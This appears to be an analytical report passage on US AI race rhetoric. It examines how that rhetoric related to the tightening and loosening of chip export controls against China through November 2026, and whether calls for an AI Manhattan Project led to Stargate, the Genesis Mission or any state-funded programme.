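The most useful new detail in the speech may have been the word "memory". Sullivan named both logic and memory chips, while Reuters, as Rhodium Group summarised it, had mentioned only logic chips. Rhodium quoted Sullivan's sentence in full but forecast controls on logic chips alone. There were other hints about memory at the time. Some American lawmakers were furious that Apple was considering YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker, as an iPhone supplier. Someone who connected their anger with the speech might have foreseen the memory controls. But professional analysts had the text and missed this detail, so a foreign ministry could easily have missed it too.

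The importance of that word is also easier to see now that the rules are public. Sullivan named biotechnology and clean energy as equally important families of technology, but the October rules restricted neither. A reader who prepared for controls on everything he called essential would have prepared for far too much.

### What China did in those weeks

There is little public evidence that anyone in China reacted to the speech. But Allen reports that China had been buying chip-making equipment far faster than its expected demand required, because it anticipated much broader controls. So at least some Chinese buyers were clearly hedging before the rules were final.

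He does not say when the purchases began, though, or connect them with any American speech. Chip-making machines usually take months to order and deliver, so stockpiling on a scale that analysts could already see in October must have begun before Sullivan spoke. The buyers may have been responding to the commission's advice, but they may equally have been responding to earlier American actions against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and against SMIC. Those actions are enough to explain the purchases, so the purchases are weak evidence that rhetoric prompted them.

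China's commerce ministry publicly objected to Nvidia's letter on 1 September, the day after the company disclosed it. Rhodium noted that Beijing had mostly avoided retaliating against export controls because it depended heavily on foreign technology. China's larger effort to replace that technology began long before these weeks and continued long after them.

The first public news gave buyers of AI chips almost no chance to prepare, because the licence requirement was already in force when Nvidia disclosed it. The government soon gave Nvidia temporary permission to continue developing the H100, support American customers and use its Hong Kong facility, as Tom's Hardware described in *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. These permissions were meant to give Nvidia time to adapt, and a Chinese cloud company could not rely on them to stockpile chips.

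The controls on equipment for chip factories took effect on the day the bureau filed them, and the limits on US persons followed five days later. A memory-chip maker that had taken Sullivan's words seriously on 16 September could have used the next three weeks to speed up deliveries already on order, buy spare parts and get as much help as possible from American engineers. It could not have found or developed a new equipment supplier in that time.

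## Why did the same race rhetoric later accompany both looser and tighter chip controls?

Until the end of 2024, American officials' talk of beating China at AI was a reliable sign that chip controls would tighten. Donald Trump's officials kept talking about winning after he took office in 2025, but over the next two years they loosened the controls about as often as they tightened them.

People who agree that America must win can disagree about how. The denial strategy is to keep chips and computing power from the rival. The diffusion strategy is to have the world, sometimes including the rival, run on American chips and software.

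### How "we must win" leads to both strategies

The denial strategy makes most sense if a decisive moment is near. According to Transformer, it became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to believe that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. If so, keeping chips from China for a few years could settle the contest, which would be worth the lost sales. Biden officials were reasoning this way when they told Axios in January 2025 that every move was meant to keep China from winning.

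Dario Amodei has been one of the strategy's main advocates outside government. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a group of democracies build AI quickly while denying their rivals key chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for joining the group. When DeepSeek's success led many people to conclude that the controls had failed, he endorsed them in a second essay, discussed in the forum post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*. By January 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*, he was comparing chip sales to China with giving nuclear weapons to North Korea.

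Supporters of diffusion mostly doubt that a decisive moment is near. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". In their view, the winner is the country whose technology everyone else builds on, and a ban hands Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have to take from Nvidia. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put this crudely on television in 2025, saying the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts.

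Much of the disagreement is about when decisive AI will arrive and when China will match American chips. If decisive AI is three years away and China needs eight years to catch up on chips, an export ban would leave China short of computing power when it mattered most. If the two timelines are reversed, the ban would mainly help Nvidia's Chinese competitors grow. An official who believes either forecast can sincerely say that America must win.

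The evidence so far poses problems for both camps. As Phenomenal World argues, DeepSeek's success counts against the controls whether or not they kept the best American chips from the company. But controls may slow a rival even if they don't stop it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* strongly criticizes the controls, but it quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic saying that DeepSeek might be a closer competitor with unlimited computing power. Anthropic benefits if people believe this, though Clark may be right.

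A different problem with the diffusion strategy is that China can buy American chips without becoming dependent on them. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) cite reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyers also bought Chinese chips. They conclude that allowing more sales did not seem to be changing China's drive to replace American technology.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" on its cover, leans towards diffusion but includes both strategies. It promises to export American AI systems to any country willing to join an American alliance, and it also aims to stop adversaries from using American innovations for their own ends.

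### Eleven changes in the controls

The table lists the main changes from 2023 to November 2026.

| Date | Change | China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | New performance thresholds for AI chips | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Many more Chinese companies and chip-making tools restricted | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule issued | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip blocked | Tighter |
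| May 2025 | Government announces it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| September 2025 | Controls extended to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies | Tighter |
| November 2025 | That extension suspended in a trade truce | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 | Looser |
| May 2026 | Licences required for Chinese companies' operations abroad | Tighter |
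| November 2026 | Rule on remote access to computing power | Tighter |

Biden's government tightened the controls each time it changed them. Under Trump, four changes tightened them and four loosened them. Some changes were much bigger than others, and another analyst might divide the list differently, but on any reasonable count, officials' talk of a race would not be enough to infer the direction of a change.

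Despite its name, the AI Diffusion Rule was part of the denial strategy. The Biden administration issued it in its last days to control where advanced chips went worldwide. It divided countries into three tiers, with few restrictions on 18 close allies and limits on most others. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* made the standard argument for diffusion when it warned that the rule might help create a rival set of AI technologies led by China. Chip companies and foreign governments protested too, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

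The Trump administration reversed itself on Nvidia's H20 chip within months. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with Biden's controls, and it was most useful for running existing AI models. Trump's officials blocked its sale in April 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then lobbied the president in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American chips, and the administration gave way that summer. No one would have predicted this from company filings. When the White House asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World.

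Permission to sell the H200 was a larger concession. Trump announced it on social media in December 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule on 13 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains the conditions. Officials had previously expected to refuse applications, but would now judge each one on its merits. A seller had to show that it shipped less than half as much total processing power to China as to American customers, and an American laboratory had to test the chips first. The president also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that China could buy almost a million H200s under these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were expected to make that year.

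The change in May 2026 partly corrected an earlier one. By not enforcing the Diffusion Rule, the government had left it unclear whether Chinese companies needed licences for chips they used outside China. On 31 May, the Commerce Department told exporters that these companies did need licences. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips exporters had shipped in the meantime.

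Both sides of the chip export debate used the same language throughout. On 14 January 2026, the day after the H200 rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race Against the Chinese Communist Party", where most speakers were sceptical of the sales. In June a Senate committee held a hearing on "American Dominance" in AI. The Action Plan had used "global dominance" to justify exports, but David Feith, a former Trump official, told the senators that preserving America's advantages required export controls (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*).

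### What the November 2026 rule does

Chinese companies could rent many of the chips they could not buy. According to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips through a Japanese company. These arrangements were legal. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces the gap in the rules to 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

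The new rule narrows that gap by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would have been about three times the limit even if each were no faster than an H200.

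Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. The bureau formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, which it had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

Supporters of both strategies could find familiar language in the announcements. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race". The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its announcement that the United States was committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology.

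### Why the rule came when it did

The scandal over Megaspeed probably made officials finish the rule sooner, but it cannot be why they started, because The Information reported in August that they were already drafting one. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sold Chinese firms computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and American investigators suspected it of diverting chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the affair. The scandal also led Huang, who had talked Trump out of the H20 ban, to resign from Nvidia in the second week of November, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

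The midterm elections of 3 November have a similar weakness as an explanation. Democrats won control of Congress, and Morrison Foerster notes that people expected the new majority to scrutinise chip policy. This gave the administration a reason to act before January. But the draft predated the result, and the scandal broke within a week of the election, so it is hard to separate the effects of the election and the scandal on the timing.

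Pressure from Congress, which had lasted much longer and came from both parties, explains why officials were working on remote access at all. In July, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter objecting to the loopholes that the administration had opened by abandoning the Diffusion Rule. But Congress had been just as unhappy in January, and the administration still allowed the H200 sales.

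By November, Treasury and the National Security Council had taken over from Commerce and written the rule. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had publicly criticised Commerce for acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Even if that is true, Bessent's intervention is the best available explanation of how a strict rule got past Commerce despite its earlier hesitation.

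Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, stresses an argument about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls believe that the first country to automate this work fully could gain a decisive lead. Amodei has also called for limits on the speed of AI development at home, and Rhodium points out that America could accept such limits only if China slowed down too. Denying China chips is then partly a way to make the race less frantic. Huang and his allies regarded self-improvement as ordinary progress. The argument clearly shaped the debate. The rule's stated aim of hindering the training of advanced models in countries of concern is weak evidence that the argument persuaded officials, because that aim is much older.

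None of these explanations accounts for the rule's timing. The administration released it just as Trump was leaving for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, though a government anxious to protect the trade truce would have waited. Perhaps officials wanted something to bargain with. Tan had pointed out in May that the power to restrict remote access could be useful in negotiations, and an interim rule is easy to revise. But there is no public evidence of this motive.

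### Which signs came first

General talk about winning did not predict the rule, because it had been just as common before the H200 sales. Several narrower signs were better predictors.

| Sign | Lead time | What it got right |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a draft rule on chips for Malaysia and Thailand, July 2025 | 16 months | Two of the five countries |
| House vote on the Remote Access Security Act, January 2026 | 10 months | Remote access, and the direction |
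| Tan's article, May 2026 | 6 months | Remote access, with no date |
| White House accusation against a Chinese AI company, July 2026 | 4 months | The problem, with no promise of a rule |
| Report that Commerce was drafting a rule, August 2026 | 11 weeks | Remote access, the direction and the department's plan to act |
| Report that Commerce was finalising the rule, 12 November 2026 | 4 days | The timing |

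The Remote Access Security Act is the most useful comparison because a foreign analyst could follow it without relying on leaks. It would extend export controls to computing power that customers use over a network. The House passed it in 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to eeNews Europe, and the vote correctly signaled the subject and direction of the November rule. The House had also passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. If a vote counts as a correct signal only when a matching rule follows within a year, the 2026 vote qualifies but the 2024 vote was a false alarm.

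The bill would also have misled an analyst about how the control would arrive, because the obvious forecast was that nothing would happen until the Senate voted, which it had not done by the summer. The bureau already had the power to attach conditions to chip exports, as Tan had explained, though it lacked good tools for data centres inside the United States, which the bill would also cover. An analyst could therefore use progress in Congress to judge what politicians wanted closed, but not reliably to predict when officials would close it.

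Bills are also a poor guide to policy when the president disagrees with Congress. The House passed the act on 12 January 2026, the day before the administration loosened chip controls with the H200 rule. Other members had proposed letting Congress review chip licences, or giving American buyers priority over Chinese buyers. Anyone forecasting chip policy from these bills would have expected tighter controls that week.

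Drafts and leaks were not always reliable either. OODA Loop's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* described a rule that did not appear within the following year. In early 2026 officials circulated a draft of a worldwide licensing system, then withdrew it in March, according to Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China* (2026). Commerce had meanwhile denied that it was going back to the Diffusion Rule, calling that rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" in a statement reproduced in 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The denial was accurate, since the November rule formally ended the Diffusion Rule, but a Chinese company would have been badly wrong to take it as a promise of easier access.

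In July, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers it reached through Thailand. His accusation deserved more attention than another warning from Moolenaar, who nearly always wants tighter controls. Kratsios belonged to an administration that had been promoting chip exports, and he was complaining about a specific way of getting around the remaining limits.

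### Does it help to know who is speaking?

If analysts cannot predict the direction of policy from race rhetoric alone, they could also consider the speaker's strategy and closeness to power. In January 2025 the obvious forecast was that controls would loosen, because David Sacks and Krishnan had joined the White House and both favoured selling American technology widely. That forecast would have been right for four of the eight changes under Trump, no better than chance. It was right about four of the five changes between May 2025 and January 2026, but wrong about the earlier H20 ban and both later changes.

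Knowing who was speaking was most useful for predicting policy when the president himself said something specific. In a December 2025 post, he said that China could buy the H200 and that the government's share would be 25 per cent. Both became policy about five weeks later. By contrast, Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy for Biden and now spoke for Anthropic, had told senators only days before the post that chips were the most important controllable factor in China's ability to catch up (Chhabra (2025)). His strategy was clear, but he no longer had any power over the decision.

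Amodei's essays have the same limitation. He called for tighter controls before the H20 reversal, the H200 sales and the November rule, so a forecaster could not have used another essay from him to predict which of these was coming. The essays may still have affected policy if they persuaded people who later gained influence over it.

It was hard to predict the November rule from speakers' strategies, mainly because influence had shifted to Bessent's department. That spring, Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard, a view that supporters of both denial and diffusion could share. The Wall Street Journal had also reported that he might lead talks with China on AI. Neither fact suggested that his department would direct what Rhodium calls the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. His criticism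 of Commerce over Megaspeed was a much better sign, but it came only days before the rule.

Knowing speakers' strategies therefore improves a forecast while the same people control the policy, but it can mislead once others take over. A foreign ministry would benefit from tracking which department is writing the rules and who influences the president, though the public often learns of such changes late.

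### Where the controls could go next

Rhodium's December analysis gives two scenarios for the rest of the decade. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the computing power available to Chinese companies, at home or by renting. A gap of 5 means the United States has five times as much.

| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
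|---|---|---|---|
| Make deals with China and let its companies rent from large American cloud firms | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce limits on renting and smuggling, and stop H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

American policy matters most in these figures if Chinese factories produce less than expected. The strict policy then leads to a gap of 17 instead of 5. If Chinese production grows quickly, the difference between the two policies is much smaller. The diffusion camp mainly worries that strict controls will make Chinese production grow faster. If the camp is right, the strict policy is less likely to lead to a gap of 17 than the table suggests.

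Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of looser and tighter controls is more likely than a steady move in either direction, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and advisers with opposite views keep gaining and losing Trump's favour. In the weeks before the analysis appeared, Commerce finally put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on its restricted list, on 23 November, and Congress was considering a ban on Blackwell sales, but the H200 licences remained available.

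Uncertainty about whether the US will loosen or tighten chip controls is a serious problem for a Chinese company deciding where to rent chips next year. It matters less to a government deciding whether to build chip factories because, in Rhodium's figures, faster domestic production narrows the gap under either American policy, from 5 to 3 under one and from 17 to 5 under the other.

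## Did calls for an AI Manhattan Project produce one?

The US executive branch can impose most chip controls on its own, but only Congress can fund a state megaproject. If race rhetoric matters because it builds support at home, its effects should be easiest to see in megaprojects. Between 2017 and 2024, several people urged or expected the US government to build powerful AI the way it had built the atomic bomb, and by late 2026 enough time had passed to check what followed.

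The Manhattan Project had four features that an AI version would need to share for the comparison to mean more than "very ambitious". The government paid for it. The Army directed it centrally, deciding which laboratories and factories did what. It was so secret that Harry Truman learned its purpose only after he became president. Everyone involved was working towards a single goal, a usable bomb. At its peak it cost 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output, a share that The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts at about $100 billion a year today.

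### Who asked for one

Sam Altman made the earliest request privately, in a 2017 pitch to intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese programme, according to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), which summarises a New Yorker report. The public heard about the pitch only years later, so Beijing could not have treated it as a public warning even if it had worked.

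In September 2020 the Future of Defense Task Force, a bipartisan group on the House Armed Services Committee, publicly told Congress and the Pentagon that the United States must win the AI race, with the Manhattan Project as its model. But its proposals under that heading were about buying weapons. It wanted every major weapons programme to consider an AI or autonomous alternative before it was funded, and new programmes to be ready for AI and for a shared command network. It also wanted the Pentagon to have more power to evaluate technology that was nearly ready for use. The government could have adopted all of this without building any AI of its own. Elsewhere in the same list, the task force acknowledged that the private sector now led the government in research and development.

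Eighteen months later, the Future of Defense Task Force (2022) rated 14 of its own 55 detailed recommendations, or 25 per cent, as fully or nearly fully carried out. It rated its three AI proposals lower: one as partly carried out, one as started and one as not carried out.

Even those grades were generous, and invoking the Manhattan Project had not noticeably helped the proposals. The proposal on AI alternatives counted as started because Congress had asked for a report on autonomy in weapons. The one on evaluating technology counted as partly carried out because the Pentagon now had to recruit software specialists.

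Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024). Its chapter *IV. The Project* is mostly a forecast. Aschenbrenner expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He predicted that the leading AI companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

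He thought this could be done without nationalising AI companies, which could work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. But he also thought that start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful. He was writing for the public and had no official audience. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a programme could work, credits him with bringing into the mainstream an idea that people in Silicon Valley had discussed for years.

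The most official call came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which sent its annual report to the leaders of Congress on 19 November 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a programme to acquire AGI was the commission's top recommendation. In *Recommendations*, the USCC asks Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund them. It also asks for a "DX rating" for AI supplies, which would oblige suppliers to fill the government's orders before almost anyone else's. Companies would still have built the technology, but the government would have paid them and set the goal.

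The USCC's recommendation is the best test of the four because Congress had created the commission to advise it, and an outsider could easily check whether Congress had followed the advice. But the recommendation named no sum, so it is hard to say how large a programme would have fulfilled it.

### Stargate and the companies that pay for it

On 21 January 2025, two months after the USCC's report, Trump appeared at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to announce Stargate. The companies planned to spend up to $500 billion on American AI data centres over four years. Stargate's size and the president's involvement made it look like what the commission had asked for, and The New Atlantis described it as a step towards a Manhattan Project. Spread evenly, $500 billion would be $125 billion a year, slightly more than the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak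 annual spending.

But the money is private, as Oracle's part in the scheme shows. Oracle provides much of the computing power that OpenAI uses. In November 2026 it finished raising $20 billion, about half by selling shares and half by borrowing (Faisal, 2026, *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded*). Oracle said this money and financing from its suppliers fully covered its contract with OpenAI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*).

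At one Stargate site under construction, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by late 2028 the site will have the computing power of 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI has also agreed to rent a ten-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026).

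Companies may even guarantee the loans, a role that would naturally fall to the government in a state megaproject. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (July 2026) described a possible arrangement in which Nvidia would guarantee the borrowing for another campus.

Other companies have also announced plans. SpaceX intends to spend more than $74 billion on campuses in Arizona and Texas, but Sean (2026), in *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes*, notes that it still needed a county permit, a power contract and a local vote on taxes. Adding up such announcements would exaggerate the build-out because some plans will fail and a campus can be counted twice, once for the company that builds it and once for the company that rents it.

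OpenAI is still asking for public help. The New Republic reports that the company called for public-private partnerships in a policy blueprint to finance the energy infrastructure that AI needs. If the federal government agreed, it would pay for part of the build-out, but that alone would not give it a say in what the data centres are used for.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project. It uses AI and supercomputers to speed up scientific research, with the goal of doubling American scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The Energy Department runs it and owns the national laboratories, some of which began as Manhattan Project sites, so the comparison has some historical basis.

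The Genesis Mission has much weaker powers than the Army had in the Manhattan Project. An executive order can direct how federal agencies use the money and computers they already have, but it cannot appropriate new money. AI companies take part in the mission voluntarily.

*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that, after a year, about 70 organisations had chosen to join the mission's consortium and companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced $159 million for larger research projects and $96 million for early-career scientists (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The department now uses grander language too, as in the title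 of its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026). That announcement counts 297 projects in the first year, so the work is spread widely rather than concentrated in one team building one machine.

For fiscal 2027 the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office in the Energy Department, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. They may have done so because the money would have come from the department's Office of Science, whose budget would have fallen from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. Together the two offices would have received $8.34 billion, only about 1 per cent more than the Office of Science had the year before. The House bill gave the new office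 nothing and raised the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion.

The House was willing to spend more on science than the president had requested, but not to create the office he wanted. A Senate draft was more favorable to Genesis, allowing up to about $468 million for related work in three Energy Department offices. In late November 2026 Congress had still not settled the budget, and the department was funded at the previous year's levels until 11 December.

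Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, told Wilkinson that funding was limiting its impact and that it could not reach the intended scale "without Congress making it their own." This strongly supports the premise that costly policy needs backing at home. It also shows that a president can compare a program to the Manhattan Project and still fail to get that backing. Congress is sometimes more willing to pay for technology, as it was with the CHIPS Act.

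### Promises, appropriations and the four features

The table separates promises and requests from money that Congress has appropriated, and from money that companies have raised or agencies have awarded.

| Programme | Promised or requested | Appropriated by Congress | Raised or awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | Up to $500 billion over four years | None for construction | Oracle raised $20 billion in November 2026 for its OpenAI contract |
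| SpaceX's two campuses | More than $74 billion | None for construction | Financing still to be shown |
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion from agencies, $2.5 billion from companies; $1.2 billion requested for the new office | 2027 budget unsettled; Senate draft allows up to $468 million | $255 million in awards in October 2026 |

None of these columns records spending. Companies usually report their total investment, not the cost of each campus, and researchers spend a government award over several years. News coverage can also blur the categories. *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) uses the agencies' commitments as the size of the whole programme. This $5 billion is more than ten times what the Senate draft would allow the Energy Department, though the draft covers only that department and the commitments cover about fifteen.

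The Pentagon's request for AI money more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. Transformer notes that the NSCAI had asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, so even the requests rose by less than half of what the commission wanted. The 2024 request, for $1.8 billion, was under 2 per cent of the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak spending. It came before both Aschenbrenner's essay and the USCC's report, so it could only have been a response to earlier calls.

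No programme has all four features.

| Programme | State money | Central direction | Secrecy | One goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes, by the Army | Yes | Yes, a bomb |
| Stargate | No | By the companies | Ordinary commercial secrecy | No, it serves many customers |
| Genesis Mission | Some | Partly, by the Energy Department | Mostly open | No, hundreds of research projects |
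| Pentagon AI | Yes | Spread over many programmes | Partly | No |
| Other private data centres | No | No | Ordinary commercial secrecy | No |

Stargate is on the scale of the Manhattan Project but is not a government programme, while Genesis is a government programme on a smaller scale. The USCC's recommendation counts as a false alarm if it is allowed two years to produce an AGI programme, because that period ended on 19 November 2026 without one. The task force's call also failed that test. Aschenbrenner's forecast is still open because its deadline is 2027 or 2028.

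### Did the callers predict the build-out but not the builder?

People who called for an AI Manhattan Project deserve some credit for predicting the scale of the buildup that followed. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner expected companies to train models on computing clusters worth more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028, before or while the government took charge. A reader in Beijing who responded by preparing for a very large increase in American computing power would have been right to do so.

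It is harder to argue that the calls produced the build-out. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle can't have planned a scheme of this size in the two months after the USCC's report, and they had commercial reasons to build data centres anyway. Race rhetoric may have helped them get permits and the president's endorsement. But a foreign analyst could have learned more from the companies' investment plans, which gave sums and locations, than from the rhetoric.

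The argument for reacting to rhetoric is also about costly policy, which only governments make. An analyst who took the USCC's recommendation as a warning would have expected an appropriations bill for AGI, and none came. Counting Stargate as a success for that forecast would mean changing what was forecast after seeing the result.

### Or did existing programmes borrow the name?

The task force is the clearest case of borrowing the name, since it applied "Manhattan Project" to purchasing reforms that defence officials could have proposed without the comparison. Genesis is harder to classify. The national laboratories already had supercomputers and scientists who used AI, and the White House wanted to fund the new office mostly by taking money from existing research. According to Zhang, Gil denies reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Even if he is right, some of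 the $5 billion from other agencies could be for work they would have funded under another name.

But some of Genesis is new. The order made one official responsible for bringing agencies together, and companies contributed computing power they might not have offered to separate laboratories. The best way to measure how much is new would be to compare total federal spending on AI research before and after the order, including any programmes that agencies cut to pay for it. Under the president's 2027 budget request, the Energy Department's share of that difference would have been small.

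Using "Manhattan Project" for other kinds of projects makes the phrase less informative to a rival. By 2026 an analyst could have learned that it could mean a purchasing reform, a private data centre or a set of science grants. The analyst would then reasonably take the phrase less seriously the next time an official used it, which would be a mistake if that official meant it literally.

### Or is the state project still to come?

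Aschenbrenner points out that the original Manhattan Project also began badly, which is a good reply to anyone who dismisses Genesis as too small. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, and the government formed a committee. Enrico Fermi, the physicist who later built the first reactor, waited months to receive $6,000 for his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. Full-scale work began only in December 1941, so the budget in the summer of that year was a poor guide to what the project would become.

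*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) gives two more reasons to expect the state to step in. It cites a RAND finding that companies may need state help to stop determined governments from stealing their models. It also notes that governments were heavily involved in earlier technologies of similar importance, such as nuclear weapons and space exploration.

The forum post *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* uses different precedents. Armies depend on electricity, steel and explosives, yet private companies developed most of them and the government remained a customer. The post also lists computing and the internet, which are weaker examples because the Pentagon paid for much of the early work on both. Still, it makes the important point that no company in 1941 could have raised the money for an atomic bomb or sold one to anyone but a government, whereas AI companies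 can raise enormous sums and have many customers. The government might therefore want control over advanced AI without needing to pay for it.

Supporters of the "still to come" view need to say when they would give it up, since otherwise any small programme could pass for an early stage of something larger. The end of 2028 would be a fair deadline for Aschenbrenner's version. Before then, the signs to watch for are two measures the USCC proposed, a DX rating for AI chips and a law allowing multiyear contracts. Either would be harder to attribute to enthusiasm for science alone, though neither would prove that a project had begun.

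Aschenbrenner also expects the change to come suddenly, as it did in March 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid to appropriating trillions of dollars within weeks. He thinks the trigger could be a frightening demonstration of a model's abilities, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated American AI companies. If he is right, earlier speeches and Congress's refusal to fund the new office in 2026 are both weak evidence about whether there will be a project in 2028. Three years of rhetoric failed to produce American rearmament, which followed the invasion of South Korea in 1950.

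A secret project might give no public warning. In 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If the government moved leading AI researchers to a secure site, Beijing might learn more from their sudden absence from conferences and journals than from another call for a Manhattan Project. The data centres would be much harder to hide than the researchers.

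### Does it matter to a rival who pays?

If Beijing mainly worries that American companies will build better AI and sell it to the rest of the world, it should measure total American computing power regardless of who paid for it, since a chip performs the same calculations whoever owns it. Private ownership would also offer Beijing limited reassurance in a crisis, because the US government could use a DX rating or a similar order to put its work ahead of everyone else's.

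Who pays affects how long the build-out is likely to last. Faisal reports that investors spent weeks questioning whether Oracle could afford its commitments to OpenAI, while share prices were falling. A company that loses its investors' confidence has to cut back. A state project could continue through a market crash, though Genesis shows that it would have to satisfy other sceptics every year.

Military planners probably care more about who controls the computers than who pays for them. Most private data centres sell their capacity to customers with varied needs. A government that wanted to train one system for one purpose would have to take much of that capacity from those customers, which would be expensive and visible.

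In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out what a rival might do if it saw such a project begin. They start from two assumptions that supporters of a race rely on, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. Without defending either assumption, they argue that anyone who accepts both should not want to race.

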